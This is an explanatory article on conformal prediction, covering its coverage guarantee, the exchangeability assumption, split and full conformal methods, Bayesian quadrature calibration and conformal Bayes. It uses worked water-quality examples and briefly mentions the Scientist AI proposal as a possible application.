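# Conformal prediction around learned probabilistic models: what its coverage guarantee assumes and what it can certify

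## Learned probabilistic models, coverage and exchangeability

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error margins around a predictive model's output. The user supplies a model, past cases with known answers, and a tolerable error rate, such as 10%. For each new case, the method returns a set of candidate answers that contains the true one at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, from a simple regression to a neural network, even if its predictions are poor. But the past cases and the new case must be exchangeable, which means, roughly, that the order in which they arrived carries no information.

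### What the models put out

The models considered here output probabilities rather than single best guesses. Suppose a river authority measures the acidity of water samples with a cheap, noisy probe and sends some samples to a laboratory for an exact result. A network trained on the authority's records could output a predictive density, which is a probability curve for the next probe reading given the season and recent rain. (If a Bayesian model computes this curve by averaging over its own uncertain parameters, the curve is called a posterior predictive density.) A network could instead output a posterior, which is a distribution over the true acidity given the probe reading. A third kind of network, a likelihood model, estimates how probable the reading would be if the true pH were, say, 7.2. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, which is the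 distribution over acidity assumed before the reading.

A predictive density or a posterior gives a 90% interval, but the true value may not fall inside it 90% of the time.

One reason for doubt is misspecification, where the process that generates the data lies outside the assumed model or prior. For example, networks are commonly trained to output the mean and variance of a Gaussian. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) points out that real outcomes usually aren't Gaussian, so the fitted width would not be reliable even with infinite data. The size of the error depends on the interval's nominal level. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, a Gaussian with exactly the right variance still gives a 90% interval with about 90% coverage, by coincidence.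 Its 99% interval contains the truth only 97.4% of the time, so it misses 2.6 times as often as it should.

A model family that contains the truth can also go wrong, because there may be too little data to identify the true model. Yoshua Bengio argues in the blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that maximum likelihood, the standard training objective, tends to select one explanation and drop others that fit equally well, so the result is sometimes confidently wrong. Bayesian averaging over all the explanations solves this in principle, but nobody can do it exactly for large models, so a second network has to approximate it. That network may leave out hypotheses that deserve high probability, include wrong ones, or give the right ones slightly wrong probabilities. Bengio worries most about the omissions, because sampling from a network will hardly ever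 produce a hypothesis to which it assigns almost no probability.

### Coverage and credible sets

Coverage is the probability that a set contains the truth. Write X for the input of a new case, Y for its true answer, C(X) for the set that a procedure returns and α for the error rate. The procedure has marginal coverage at level 1 − α if

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Marginal coverage is averaged over both new cases and the calibration set, the cases with known answers that the method uses to compute its cut-off. Conditional coverage is the probability of coverage for one particular input, and it is much harder to achieve.

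A credible set holds a stated share, say 90%, of a Bayesian posterior's probability. That share is calculated from the model, whereas coverage is how often the sets contain the true value in actual cases. The two agree, on average over cases, when the prior and the likelihood are right. The river example shows how much they can differ when the prior is wrong.

Suppose the authority assumes that a sample's true pH varies around the river's usual value with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the probe adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior centred halfway between the usual value and the probe reading, with a 90% credible interval that extends 0.116 to either side. If the true pH actually varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval's coverage falls to 54%, but its width stays the same because it depends only on the assumed figures.

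A conformal procedure can start from the same faulty model. It takes calibration samples, which are past samples with exact laboratory results, and for each one measures the distance between the centre of the model's prediction and the result. This distance is a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse a candidate answer fits. The procedure then picks a cut-off that about 90% of the distances do not exceed, and the prediction set for a new sample contains every value whose score is at or below that cut-off. With many calibration samples, the cut-off is about 0.26.

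| | Credible interval | Its coverage | Conformal prediction set | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior right | ±0.116 | 90% | ±0.116 | 90% |
| Prior too narrow | ±0.116 | 54% | ±0.26 | 90% |

Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, describe the same pattern in general terms. When the data depart from the assumed model, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives misleading results that look just as good as they did when the model was correct. Conformal sets remain valid but become less efficient, meaning they are larger on average at the same coverage level. Validity alone is of limited use, and Gammerman and Vovk acknowledge that "truth can be uninformative and so useless". Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of scores that are pure random noise. The sets still have 90% coverage, because each is a random sample of the possible labels large enough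 to include the true one that often.

One advantage of the credible interval is that, if its assumptions hold, its 90% applies to this particular sample given its reading. The ±0.26 interval has 90% coverage only on average. In the more variable river, it contains the truth about 99% of the time when the probe reads the usual value, but about 58% of the time when the reading is 0.6 away from that value.

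### Exchangeability

Cases are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example with two variables, each of which is 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8, and the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8. The variables are exchangeable because (0,1) and (1,0) are equally probable. They are not independent, however. Each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so if they were independent, every pair would have probability 1/4.

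Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, because their joint density is a product, f(z₁) × f(z₂) × … × f(zₙ), whose value does not depend on the order of its factors. Random draws without replacement from a fixed set are exchangeable too. So if the river authority shuffles its archive of old samples, calibrates on some and tests on the rest, the cases are exchangeable even if the river changed over the years.

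A drifting series is not exchangeable. If two independent Gaussian readings have the same standard deviation, and the second has a mean one standard deviation higher, the second exceeds the first with probability 0.76. If the readings were exchangeable, both orders would be equally likely and the probability would be 0.5. The authority faces this problem when it calibrates on the archive and applies the cut-off to next year's water, and its 90% coverage may then fail.

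If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the scorer (the fixed function, such as a trained network, that assigns a number to each pair of input and candidate answer) came from other data, then the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among all the scores, ties aside. The cut-off relies on nothing else. The method can also be read as a permutation test, which compares a data set with reshuffled copies of itself. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) analyses it this way and reaches the same condition, that the data must be exchangeable but the scores can be anything. Exchangeability is still a real restriction. Gammerman and Vovk, who assume independent draws from one distribution, call that a strong assumption, though a much weaker one than a parametric model with a prior.

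### Where the method came from

Vladimir Vovk studied in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, who in the 1970s and 1980s was asking when a finite string of zeros and ones counts as random. Kolmogorov's answer used program length, so that an item is atypical of a string if a very short program can pick it out. According to the history in Angelopoulos and Bates, this measure of atypicality later became the nonconformity score. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999.

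In the mid-1990s, the support vector machine was the most successful new classifier. It separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the training points on or near it, called the support vectors. It classified very well but gave no usable measure of confidence. To address this, Gammerman (2025), in *Machine Learning*, the reissued text of a 1996 inaugural lecture, proposed reasoning directly from the known cases to the one new case, without first learning a general rule. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) set out the details in *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper that they later posted online.

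They added the new point to the training data twice, once under each label, and fit the support vector machine both times. In the fit with the true label, the new point is no more likely than any other to be a support vector. For example, consider telling a handwritten 2 from a 7, with 800 training images and one new image. If the fit that labels the new image "2" has 40 support vectors among its 801 points, and the new image is one of them, then either the image is not a 2 or an event with a 5% chance has occurred. One can therefore predict 7 with 95% confidence. In their experiment on US postal digits, always choosing the more confident label produced five errors on 100 test images, while the ordinary support vector machine made one. They therefore kept the machine's predictions and used the new calculation only to attach a confidence to each. Conformal prediction is still used this way.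 The model makes the predictions, and a separate step, which requires no assumptions about the model, provides the guarantee.

Refitting a model for every candidate answer is impractical for a large network. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, which fits the model once and sets other cases aside for calibration. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk. About a decade later, Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues popularized conformal prediction among statisticians in the United States.

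Conformal prediction has spread since then in large part because modern models are opaque. Gammerman and Vovk had already complained that some of the tightest theoretical bounds on the probability of error came out above 1 even for fairly clean data, which makes them worthless. Deep networks are harder still to analyse, and Angelopoulos and colleagues say the method's main appeal is that it gives formal guarantees at finite sample sizes without any such analysis. It is also easy to apply, since an image classifier needs only about 500 fresh labelled images and a few lines of code. The *Washington Post* used it to estimate the votes still outstanding on the night of the 2020 US presidential election. In a remark added to the lecture in 2025, Gammerman hopes that conformal predictors could bring a notion of ground truth to large language models. That seems to ask too much of them, because any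 truth in the procedure comes from the known answers in the calibration set, which somebody has to supply.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Some proposed systems would rely heavily on learned probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals and takes no actions, as a safer alternative to AI agents and as a check on them. One component generates theories to explain the data. Another, a neural network they call the inference machine, answers questions by approximating an average over the theories. The weight of a theory H given data D is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H). The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival has to make the data about a thousand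 times more probable to have equal weight.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a generator that proposes causal theories in a form people are meant to be able to inspect, and a separate, neutral estimator that assigns their probabilities. But the estimator is a neural network, so people cannot read how it ranks the theories. The likelihoods can have the same problem. A theory about the world at large leaves most things unstated, and computing its likelihood means summing over all of them, so Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice the inference machine may have to estimate the result. They expect it to underestimate the likelihood of theories that take a lot of computation to use, which lowers their ranking. They see some sense in this, since chemists use chemistry instead of the equations of quantum physics for the same reason. The newest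 formal version, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, concedes that the ideal posterior can itself be mistaken, through misspecification, insufficient data or a bad prior, and that limited compute restricts how closely the network approximates it. More compute improves only the approximation. Anyone relying on the ranking therefore has good reason to want a guarantee on the scores that comes from outside the network. Conformal prediction is an obvious candidate because it works with any scorer without modifying it, although it guarantees the coverage of a set and not the accuracy of a score.

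## Split conformal prediction step by step

Suppose the river authority buys a network that predicts a sample's nitrate concentration from cheap sensor readings. The network outputs a predictive density over concentrations in milligrams per litre, and the vendor discloses nothing about how it works. The authority wants a set of concentrations that contains the laboratory result at least 80% of the time. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction, can produce such a set using a few samples that the laboratory has already analysed.

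### The algorithm

1. Fix a scorer s(x, y), which gives a nonconformity score to any input x paired with any candidate answer y. Any data may go into building it except the calibration cases and the new case.
2. Compute the scores of the n calibration cases, each with its true answer, and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold λ is the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than n, set λ to infinity.
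4. For a new input x, return every candidate y with s(x, y) ≤ λ.

Split conformal prediction can't use the calibration cases to train the model, unlike full conformal prediction, the original version, which refits the model for every candidate outcome.

The n+1 in the third step matters when there are few calibration cases. Suppose there are ten and the target is 80%. Eight of the ten scores fall at or below the eighth smallest, but using that score as the threshold gives a new case coverage of only 8/11, or 73%. The formula gives k = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, and the ninth smallest score has coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the correction by treating the share of calibration cases above the threshold as a noisy estimate of the future error rate, which should therefore be held to α − (1−α)/n instead of α. In this example the limit is 12%, which allows at most one calibration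 case above the threshold.

### Why the coverage holds

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case paired with its true answer. We can't compute Sₙ₊₁ until the laboratory reports that answer, but the proof uses only the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among the n + 1 scores.

By the definition of the set, the truth is in it exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ λ. Since the scorer is fixed and the cases are exchangeable, the n+1 scores are exchangeable too. Assume for now that no two of them are equal. Then the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the n+1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1). The new score lies below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is k or lower. Therefore

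P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α,

because k is at least (n+1)(1−α). If k exceeds n, the set contains every candidate and the truth is in it automatically.

The same argument also gives an upper bound on coverage. Rounding up adds less than 1, so k is less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1, and coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 90.1%.

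Ties among the scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not. For example, if every pair gets the same score, the threshold equals that score, every candidate passes, and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest adding a little random noise to the scores, which breaks the ties and restores the upper bound. That bound limits coverage rather than set size, so a bad model still produces wide sets, though no wider than needed to make up for its errors.

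In practice, it is easy to end up with scores that are not exchangeable even when the cases are. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes an analyst who compares two trained models' errors on the calibration cases, keeps the better model and calibrates it on those same cases. The 1 − α guarantee no longer applies. The analyst picked the model partly because it happened to do well on these particular cases, so their scores tend to be lower than a new case's score. Choosing the model on a separate batch of cases avoids the problem. The training data can still come from the same source as the calibration data, provided the two are split at random.

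### An example with nine cases

The nonconformity score is the negative logarithm of the density that the network gives to the answer, as in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026). A low density gives a high score, and s(x, y) ≤ λ exactly when the density is at least e^(−λ). Only the order of the scores matters, so the plain negative density, which Angelopoulos and Bates use, gives the same sets.

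The authority has laboratory results for nine samples, and their scores in order are

0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.6, 4.1.

With α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 2.6. The set for a new sample contains every concentration whose density under the network is at least e^(−2.6), or about 0.074. Because 8/10 is exactly 0.8, the coverage is exactly 80% if there are no ties.

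Suppose the network outputs a Gaussian density with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 for the next sample. The density is above 0.074 from about 3.2 to 6.8 milligrams per litre, and that interval is the prediction set. P-values give the same set. A candidate's p-value is the share of the ten scores (the nine calibration scores and the candidate's own) that are at least as high as the candidate's, and the set contains every candidate whose p-value is greater than α.

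| Candidate (mg/l) | Density | Score | p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.92 | 0.7 | yes |
| 6 | 0.242 | 1.42 | 0.5 | yes |
| 6.5 | 0.130 | 2.04 | 0.3 | yes |
| 7 | 0.054 | 2.92 | 0.2 | no |
| 8 | 0.004 | 5.42 | 0.1 | no |

With nine calibration cases, the p-values can take only ten different values. A p-value of 0.3 for the candidate 6.5 means that a true answer would score this high or higher about 30% of the time, not that 6.5 has a 30% chance of being the true answer.

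The calculation doesn't check whether the network's densities are correct. If the vendor's software reported every density ten times too high, the nine scores, the threshold and the candidates' scores would all fall by 2.3, and the sets would be identical. So the method works with a likelihood model that is correct only up to an unknown constant factor, as long as the factor is the same for every input. For the same reason, valid sets don't show that the factor is right.

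The fixed cut-off on density also makes the interval widen and then shrink as the standard deviation grows. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives an interval of ±1.8, and one with a standard deviation of 3 gives ±3.2. At 5, only the area around the peak reaches the cut-off of 0.074, and the interval shrinks to ±1.9. Above about 5.4, the density never reaches the cut-off and the set is empty. The authority would therefore get its narrowest answers both when the network predicts a small standard deviation and when it predicts a very large one. The overall 80% coverage still holds, because higher coverage on other samples makes up for the empty sets. Using the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation as the score would avoid the problem.

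Suppose the authority now asks for 90% coverage. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, and the threshold is the largest score, 4.1. With eight calibration cases, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every concentration. The new score has a one in nine chance of being the highest of the nine, so no finite threshold taken from eight scores can guarantee an error rate below one in nine, and 90% coverage allows only one in ten. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases before it can exclude anything, which is 9 cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

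### How far one calibration set can mislead

The 80% coverage is partly an average over calibration sets, but the authority has only one and will use its threshold of 2.6 for months. If the nine calibration samples happened to be easy to predict, the threshold is too low and every later prediction set will be too small.

This makes the errors come in clusters. Suppose twenty new samples arrive. All twenty sets contain the truth if all twenty scores fall below the eighth calibration score, which happens exactly when the two highest of the 29 scores both belong to calibration cases. That has probability (9 × 8)/(29 × 28), or 8.9%. If each sample had an independent 80% chance of being covered, the probability would be 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. Long runs of success are several times more common than under independence, and so are runs with many failures.

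For independent cases from a single distribution, the spread has an exact form, which Vovk derived and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove. Each score has a percentile, the share of all future cases that would score lower. If the scores have no ties, these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any scorer and any data. A threshold's coverage is its percentile, so the coverage that the authority will get is distributed like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution.

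For the nine samples this is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. The last column of the table below shows why the standard deviation matters more than how often coverage falls short.

| Calibration cases | Target | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of being below target | Chance of being over 5 points below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | 80.0% | 12.1 points | 44% | 30% |
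| 100 | 90% | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90.0% | 0.95 points | 48% | under 0.001% |

With more calibration data, the chance that coverage falls below the target stays just under one half, but the shortfall shrinks. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, because coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution of coverage, and that the distribution's lower tail gives the frequency of calibration sets with low coverage.

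Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose a stricter nominal level so that coverage reaches the target with a stated probability over the draw of the calibration set, not just on average. With 1,000 cases, only a small change is needed. Taking the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st makes coverage at least 90% for about 95% of calibration sets. With nine cases, even the largest score reaches 80% coverage for only 87% of calibration sets, because the chance that all nine scores fall in the bottom 80% is 0.8⁹, or 13%. The authority would need 14 samples to be 95% sure of 80% coverage.

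Coverage measured on fresh cases varies because the test set is finite, as well as the calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction* gives the formula. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 points around 90%, so a reading of 88.5% does not indicate a bug. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) separates the same two sources of variation.

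The Beta result needs independence, while average coverage needs only exchangeability. Suppose an archive holds exactly ten samples with different scores, and the authority picks nine at random for calibration and applies the threshold to the tenth. The ten cases are exchangeable, so the average coverage is 80%. But once the nine are picked, the tenth is determined, and its prediction set either contains the true value or doesn't. The coverage given the calibration set is therefore 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. In full conformal prediction, even independence isn't enough to control coverage given the training set. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which a fraction of training sets close to α gives no coverage at all.

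### Calibration as Bayesian quadrature

The Beta distribution describes how coverage varies over the calibration sets that the authority might have drawn. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, argue that a user would rather have a statement about the calibration set they actually have, and derive one by treating calibration as a numerical integration problem.

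Quadrature means estimating the area under a curve from its height at a few points. Bayesian quadrature starts with a prior over possible curves, updates it on the observed heights, and gives a probability distribution for the area instead of a single estimate.

The curve here comes from a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction set does on one case. For coverage, the loss is 1 if the set misses the truth and 0 otherwise. For a fixed threshold, the curve plots the losses of all future cases, sorted from smallest to largest, against their position in that order, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the average future loss, which for coverage is the error rate. Each calibration case gives the curve's height at one point, but that point's position is unknown because nobody knows what share of future cases would have a smaller loss.

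Snell and Griffiths get around this with an old result about tolerance regions. For independent draws from a continuous distribution, the n positions behave like n uniform random numbers. They cut the line into n+1 gaps, and the lengths of the gaps U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ follow the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, under which every way of dividing the line is equally likely. The curve never falls, so within each gap it can be no higher than the next observed loss. In the last gap it can be no higher than B, the largest loss possible. Adding up the gaps gives an upper bound on the average loss,

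L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where ℓ₍₁₎ to ℓ₍ₙ₎ are the calibration losses in increasing order. L⁺ is random because the gaps are.

For the nine nitrate samples and a threshold of 2.6, eight losses are 0, one is 1, and B is 1, so L⁺ is the sum of the last two gaps. Its mean is 2/10, which equals α. The framework recovers split conformal prediction by choosing the smallest threshold at which the mean of L⁺ is at most α. It also gives the full distribution of L⁺, and the probability that L⁺ is at most 0.2 is only 56%. Snell and Griffiths propose choosing the smallest threshold at which that probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. Here even the largest score, 4.1, reaches only 87%, so reaching 95% would require more samples.

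These numbers match the ones from the Beta distribution above because, for plain coverage, L⁺ depends only on how many calibration scores exceed the threshold, not on their values. The Bayesian rule therefore picks the same score as the stricter nominal level in Angelopoulos and colleagues. Lou and Luo (2026) make the general point in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* that Bayesian credibility and frequentist confidence coincide in this setting. The Bayesian version adds more when the loss can take values other than 0 and 1, because L⁺ then depends on the sizes of the observed losses.

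Snell and Griffiths test the Bayesian rule on losses of that kind against conformal risk control, a generalisation of split conformal prediction that keeps the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, below α. In a synthetic experiment, each loss was the share of four uniform random numbers that exceeded the threshold λ, so the true average loss was exactly 1 − λ. They set α at 0.4 and ran 10,000 trials with 10 calibration cases each. Conformal risk control chose a threshold with a true average loss above 0.4 in 20.92% of the trials, while the Bayesian rule, set at 95%, did so in 0.11%.

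That is a large improvement in safety, but the target was 5%, and 0.11% is a sign of excessive caution. The average true loss under the Bayesian rule was 0.176, less than half of what the user had accepted, compared with 0.336 under conformal risk control. With only ten cases the gaps are wide, so assuming the worst within each one makes the rule too cautious.

The second experiment used 1,000 calibration images from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects. The model returns a set of labels for each image, and the loss is the share of the image's objects missing from the set. Snell and Griffiths again used 10,000 random splits and added a third method, risk-controlling prediction sets, which relies on a general-purpose probability inequality.

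| Method | Trials above the target loss | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Bayesian quadrature at 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |

With more data the Bayesian rule comes close to its 5% target, and its sets are only about 4% larger than those of conformal risk control. This is the stronger of the two results. Conformal risk control's 43.76% overshoot rate is less bad than it looks, because a method that controls the average will overshoot in nearly half of all trials however much data it has, as the Beta table showed for coverage. The rate also doesn't measure the size of the overshoots, which were probably small with 1,000 images.

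There is less independent evidence. Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a diabetes data set of 442 patients, using roughly 77 of them for calibration and aiming for 80% coverage with 80% confidence. Over 50 random splits, its coverage averaged 79.3%, with a spread of 5.5 points. A rule that met the aim should average about 84% with that many calibration cases. Ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 78.7%, with intervals of almost the same width. The implementation or the splits may explain the shortfall, but the experiment doesn't show the extra protection that the theory predicts.

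Snell and Griffiths's claim that their bound holds for any prior consistent with the calibration data is too strong if taken literally. A user might be certain, from long experience with this vendor, that a threshold of 2.6 misses the truth half the time. Eight successes in nine samples are unlikely on that view but not impossible, so the user's posterior still gives no probability to an error rate below 20%, while L⁺ gives it 56%. They differ because the argument assigns the Dirichlet distribution to the positions after seeing the losses, although that distribution describes the positions before the losses are seen. Lou and Luo's derivation makes the assumption easier to see. They put an explicit prior on the distribution of cases, let its weight go to zero, and arrive at the same Dirichlet weights on the calibration cases. L⁺ is therefore best read as the view of someone with almost no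 prior knowledge, and it can't represent a user who has good reason for suspicion.

Snell and Griffiths list two conditions: the loss must have a known upper limit, and future cases must be independent draws from the distribution that produced the calibration cases. They motivate the work with a passage from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which an astronaut wants the odds for this particular vehicle, not for an imaginary population of vehicles. Their method meets that demand only in part. It uses the calibration set at hand instead of averaging over hypothetical ones, but L⁺ still averages over future cases, so the chance of an error for a particular water sample may be much higher or lower. If the river changes, a larger calibration set can make the results worse. In Lou and Luo's experiments with shifted data, the unweighted Bayesian rule missed its target more often as the calibration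 set grew, because the extra cases reduced its uncertainty about the old distribution.

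## Bayesian models as scorers

Split conformal prediction holds back labelled cases for calibration. This does little harm when there are thousands of cases but a lot when there are only a few dozen, which is often all that a Bayesian analyst has. Full conformal prediction uses every case both to fit the model and to set the cut-off. It needs far more computation, but a shortcut reduces this for Bayesian models.

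### Full conformal prediction

Suppose the river authority has nitrate results for four samples, 4.0, 4.6, 5.0 and 5.4 milligrams per litre, and wants an 80% prediction set for a fifth. Its model is the average, and the nonconformity score is the distance from the average. Scoring the four known values against their own average gives an interval that is too narrow, because those values pulled the average towards themselves and the fifth did not. Their average is 4.75 and the largest distance from it is 0.75, so this method accepts everything from 4.0 to 5.5.

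Full conformal prediction removes this advantage:

1. Pick a candidate answer for the new case and add it to the data as if it were true.
2. Fit the model to all n+1 cases.
3. Score all n+1 cases with the fitted model.
4. Compute the candidate's p-value, the share of the n+1 scores that are at least as high as its own.
5. Repeat for every candidate, and keep those with a p-value above α.

Adding the candidate 7 moves the average to 5.2. The candidate is then 1.8 from the average and no other value is more than 1.2 away, so its p-value is 1/5 and it is excluded. Adding 5.9 instead moves the average to 4.98. The candidate is 0.92 away, but the known value 4.0 is 0.98 away, so the p-value is 2/5 and 5.9 is included. Testing every candidate this way gives a set from 3.67 to 6.0, which is about 1.5 times as wide as the tempting interval.

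The coverage proof for split conformal prediction also applies when the model is refitted with each candidate answer. If the candidate is the true answer, the enlarged data set consists of n+1 real, exchangeable cases, and their scores are also exchangeable provided that the fitting procedure treats all the cases alike. Refits with false candidates affect the size of the prediction set but not its coverage.

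The fit must therefore be symmetric, meaning that shuffling the n+1 cases leaves the fitted model unchanged. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, point out an easy way to break this condition. An analyst tunes a setting, such as the penalty in the lasso (a regression method that shrinks coefficients towards zero), by cross-validation on the n known cases, then runs full conformal prediction with it fixed. The guarantee no longer applies because the new case had no part in the tuning.

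When the answer is continuous, the analyst cannot try every candidate value, so in practice they try a grid of perhaps 100. The grid makes the coverage approximate, though in Fong and Holmes's checks it changed average coverage by at most 0.008.

### The posterior predictive density as a score

Conformal Bayes is full conformal prediction with a Bayesian model as the scorer. Write D⁺ for the known cases plus the candidate, θ for the model's parameters and f(y | x, θ) for the density that the model gives to an answer y when the parameters are θ. The posterior predictive density of case i is

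p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D⁺) = ∫ f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) p(θ | D⁺) dθ,

and the nonconformity score is this density with a minus sign.

The score is symmetric because of the form of the posterior,

p(θ | D⁺) ∝ p(θ) × f(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × f(yₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁, θ).

Each case contributes one factor, and the order of the factors doesn't matter. This holds even if the prior or the likelihood is wrong. The tuning problem also disappears if the analyst puts a prior on the penalty, because the posterior then weights the penalty's possible values using all n+1 cases.

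For the four nitrate samples, take a Gaussian model with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior on the mean. The predictive density is then a Gaussian centred on the average of the four samples and the candidate value, so it ranks values by distance from that average and gives the same set, 3.67 to 6.0. If the prior instead puts the mean at 8 with near certainty, the ordinary Bayesian 80% interval runs from 6.7 to 9.3 and contains none of the four samples. Conformal Bayes ranks values by distance from 8. The farthest sample, 4.0, is four units away, so the set runs from 4 to 12. Its coverage is still 80%, but it is more than three times as wide as the flat-prior set. A prior that put the mean at 5 with the same certainty would give 4 to 6, which is narrower than the flat-prior set.

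Fong and Holmes trace the idea to a 2001 conference paper by Melluish, Saunders, Nouretdinov and Vovk, *Comparing the Bayes and Typicalness Frameworks*, and to the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. Early work called it "de-Bayesing" and dealt with conjugate models, in which the posterior has a simple formula. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, proposed the same procedure as a hypothesis test. For each candidate value, the analyst tests whether the new observation equals it, using the Bayesian predictive density as the test statistic, and keeps the values the test does not reject. The word "Frasian" honours the statistician Don Fraser, who had urged Bayesians to check how often their intervals contain the truth.

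Wasserman illustrates the procedure with two observations, a prior centred on 0 and a 95% target. When the true mean is 0, the prior agrees with the data. When the true mean is 5, the ordinary Bayesian region is invalid, and the "frequentized" region is longer to make up for the bad prior. The example shows the direction of the effect but not 95% coverage, because the printed formula leaves the candidate's own score out of the p-value. The formula therefore excludes any candidate that has the worst of the three scores, which gives coverage of 2/3. With three scores, a valid p-value can't be below 1/3, so the correct 95% region is the whole line.

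### Add-one-in weights

Most Bayesian models have no simple formula for the posterior, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to draw many parameter values approximately from it. In Fong and Holmes's diabetes experiment, one MCMC run took about 22 seconds. Refitting the model for each of 100 candidates for each of 133 test patients would have taken more than three days.

Their shortcut uses the fact that only one case changes between refits. By Bayes' rule, adding the candidate y at the input x to the known data D multiplies the posterior by one more likelihood factor:

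p(θ | D⁺) = p(θ | D) × f(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, D).

The denominator does not depend on θ. Substituting this into the predictive density of case i gives

p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D⁺) = ∫ f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) f(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ / ∫ f(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Both integrals are averages over the original posterior, so samples θ₁, …, θ_T from a single MCMC run are enough to estimate them. Each sample gets a weight proportional to the density that it gives the candidate,

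w_t = f(y | x, θ_t) / [f(y | x, θ₁) + … + f(y | x, θ_T)],

and the refitted density of case i is approximately w₁ f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ₁) + … + w_T f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ_T). Fong and Holmes call this "add-one-in" importance sampling, by analogy with leave-one-out cross-validation.

In the nitrate example, suppose the posterior samples for the mean are 4.15, 4.75 and 5.35 (a real run would have thousands), and the candidate is 5.9. The candidate's densities under the three samples are 0.086, 0.206 and 0.343. Normalizing these gives the samples weights of 0.14, 0.32 and 0.54.

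| | Density without the candidate in the data | Density after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Known value 4.0 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Candidate 5.9 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Without the reweighting, the candidate fits worse than 4.0 because the posterior was already fitted to 4.0. With the reweighting, the candidate fits better than 4.0, as it does in an exact refit.

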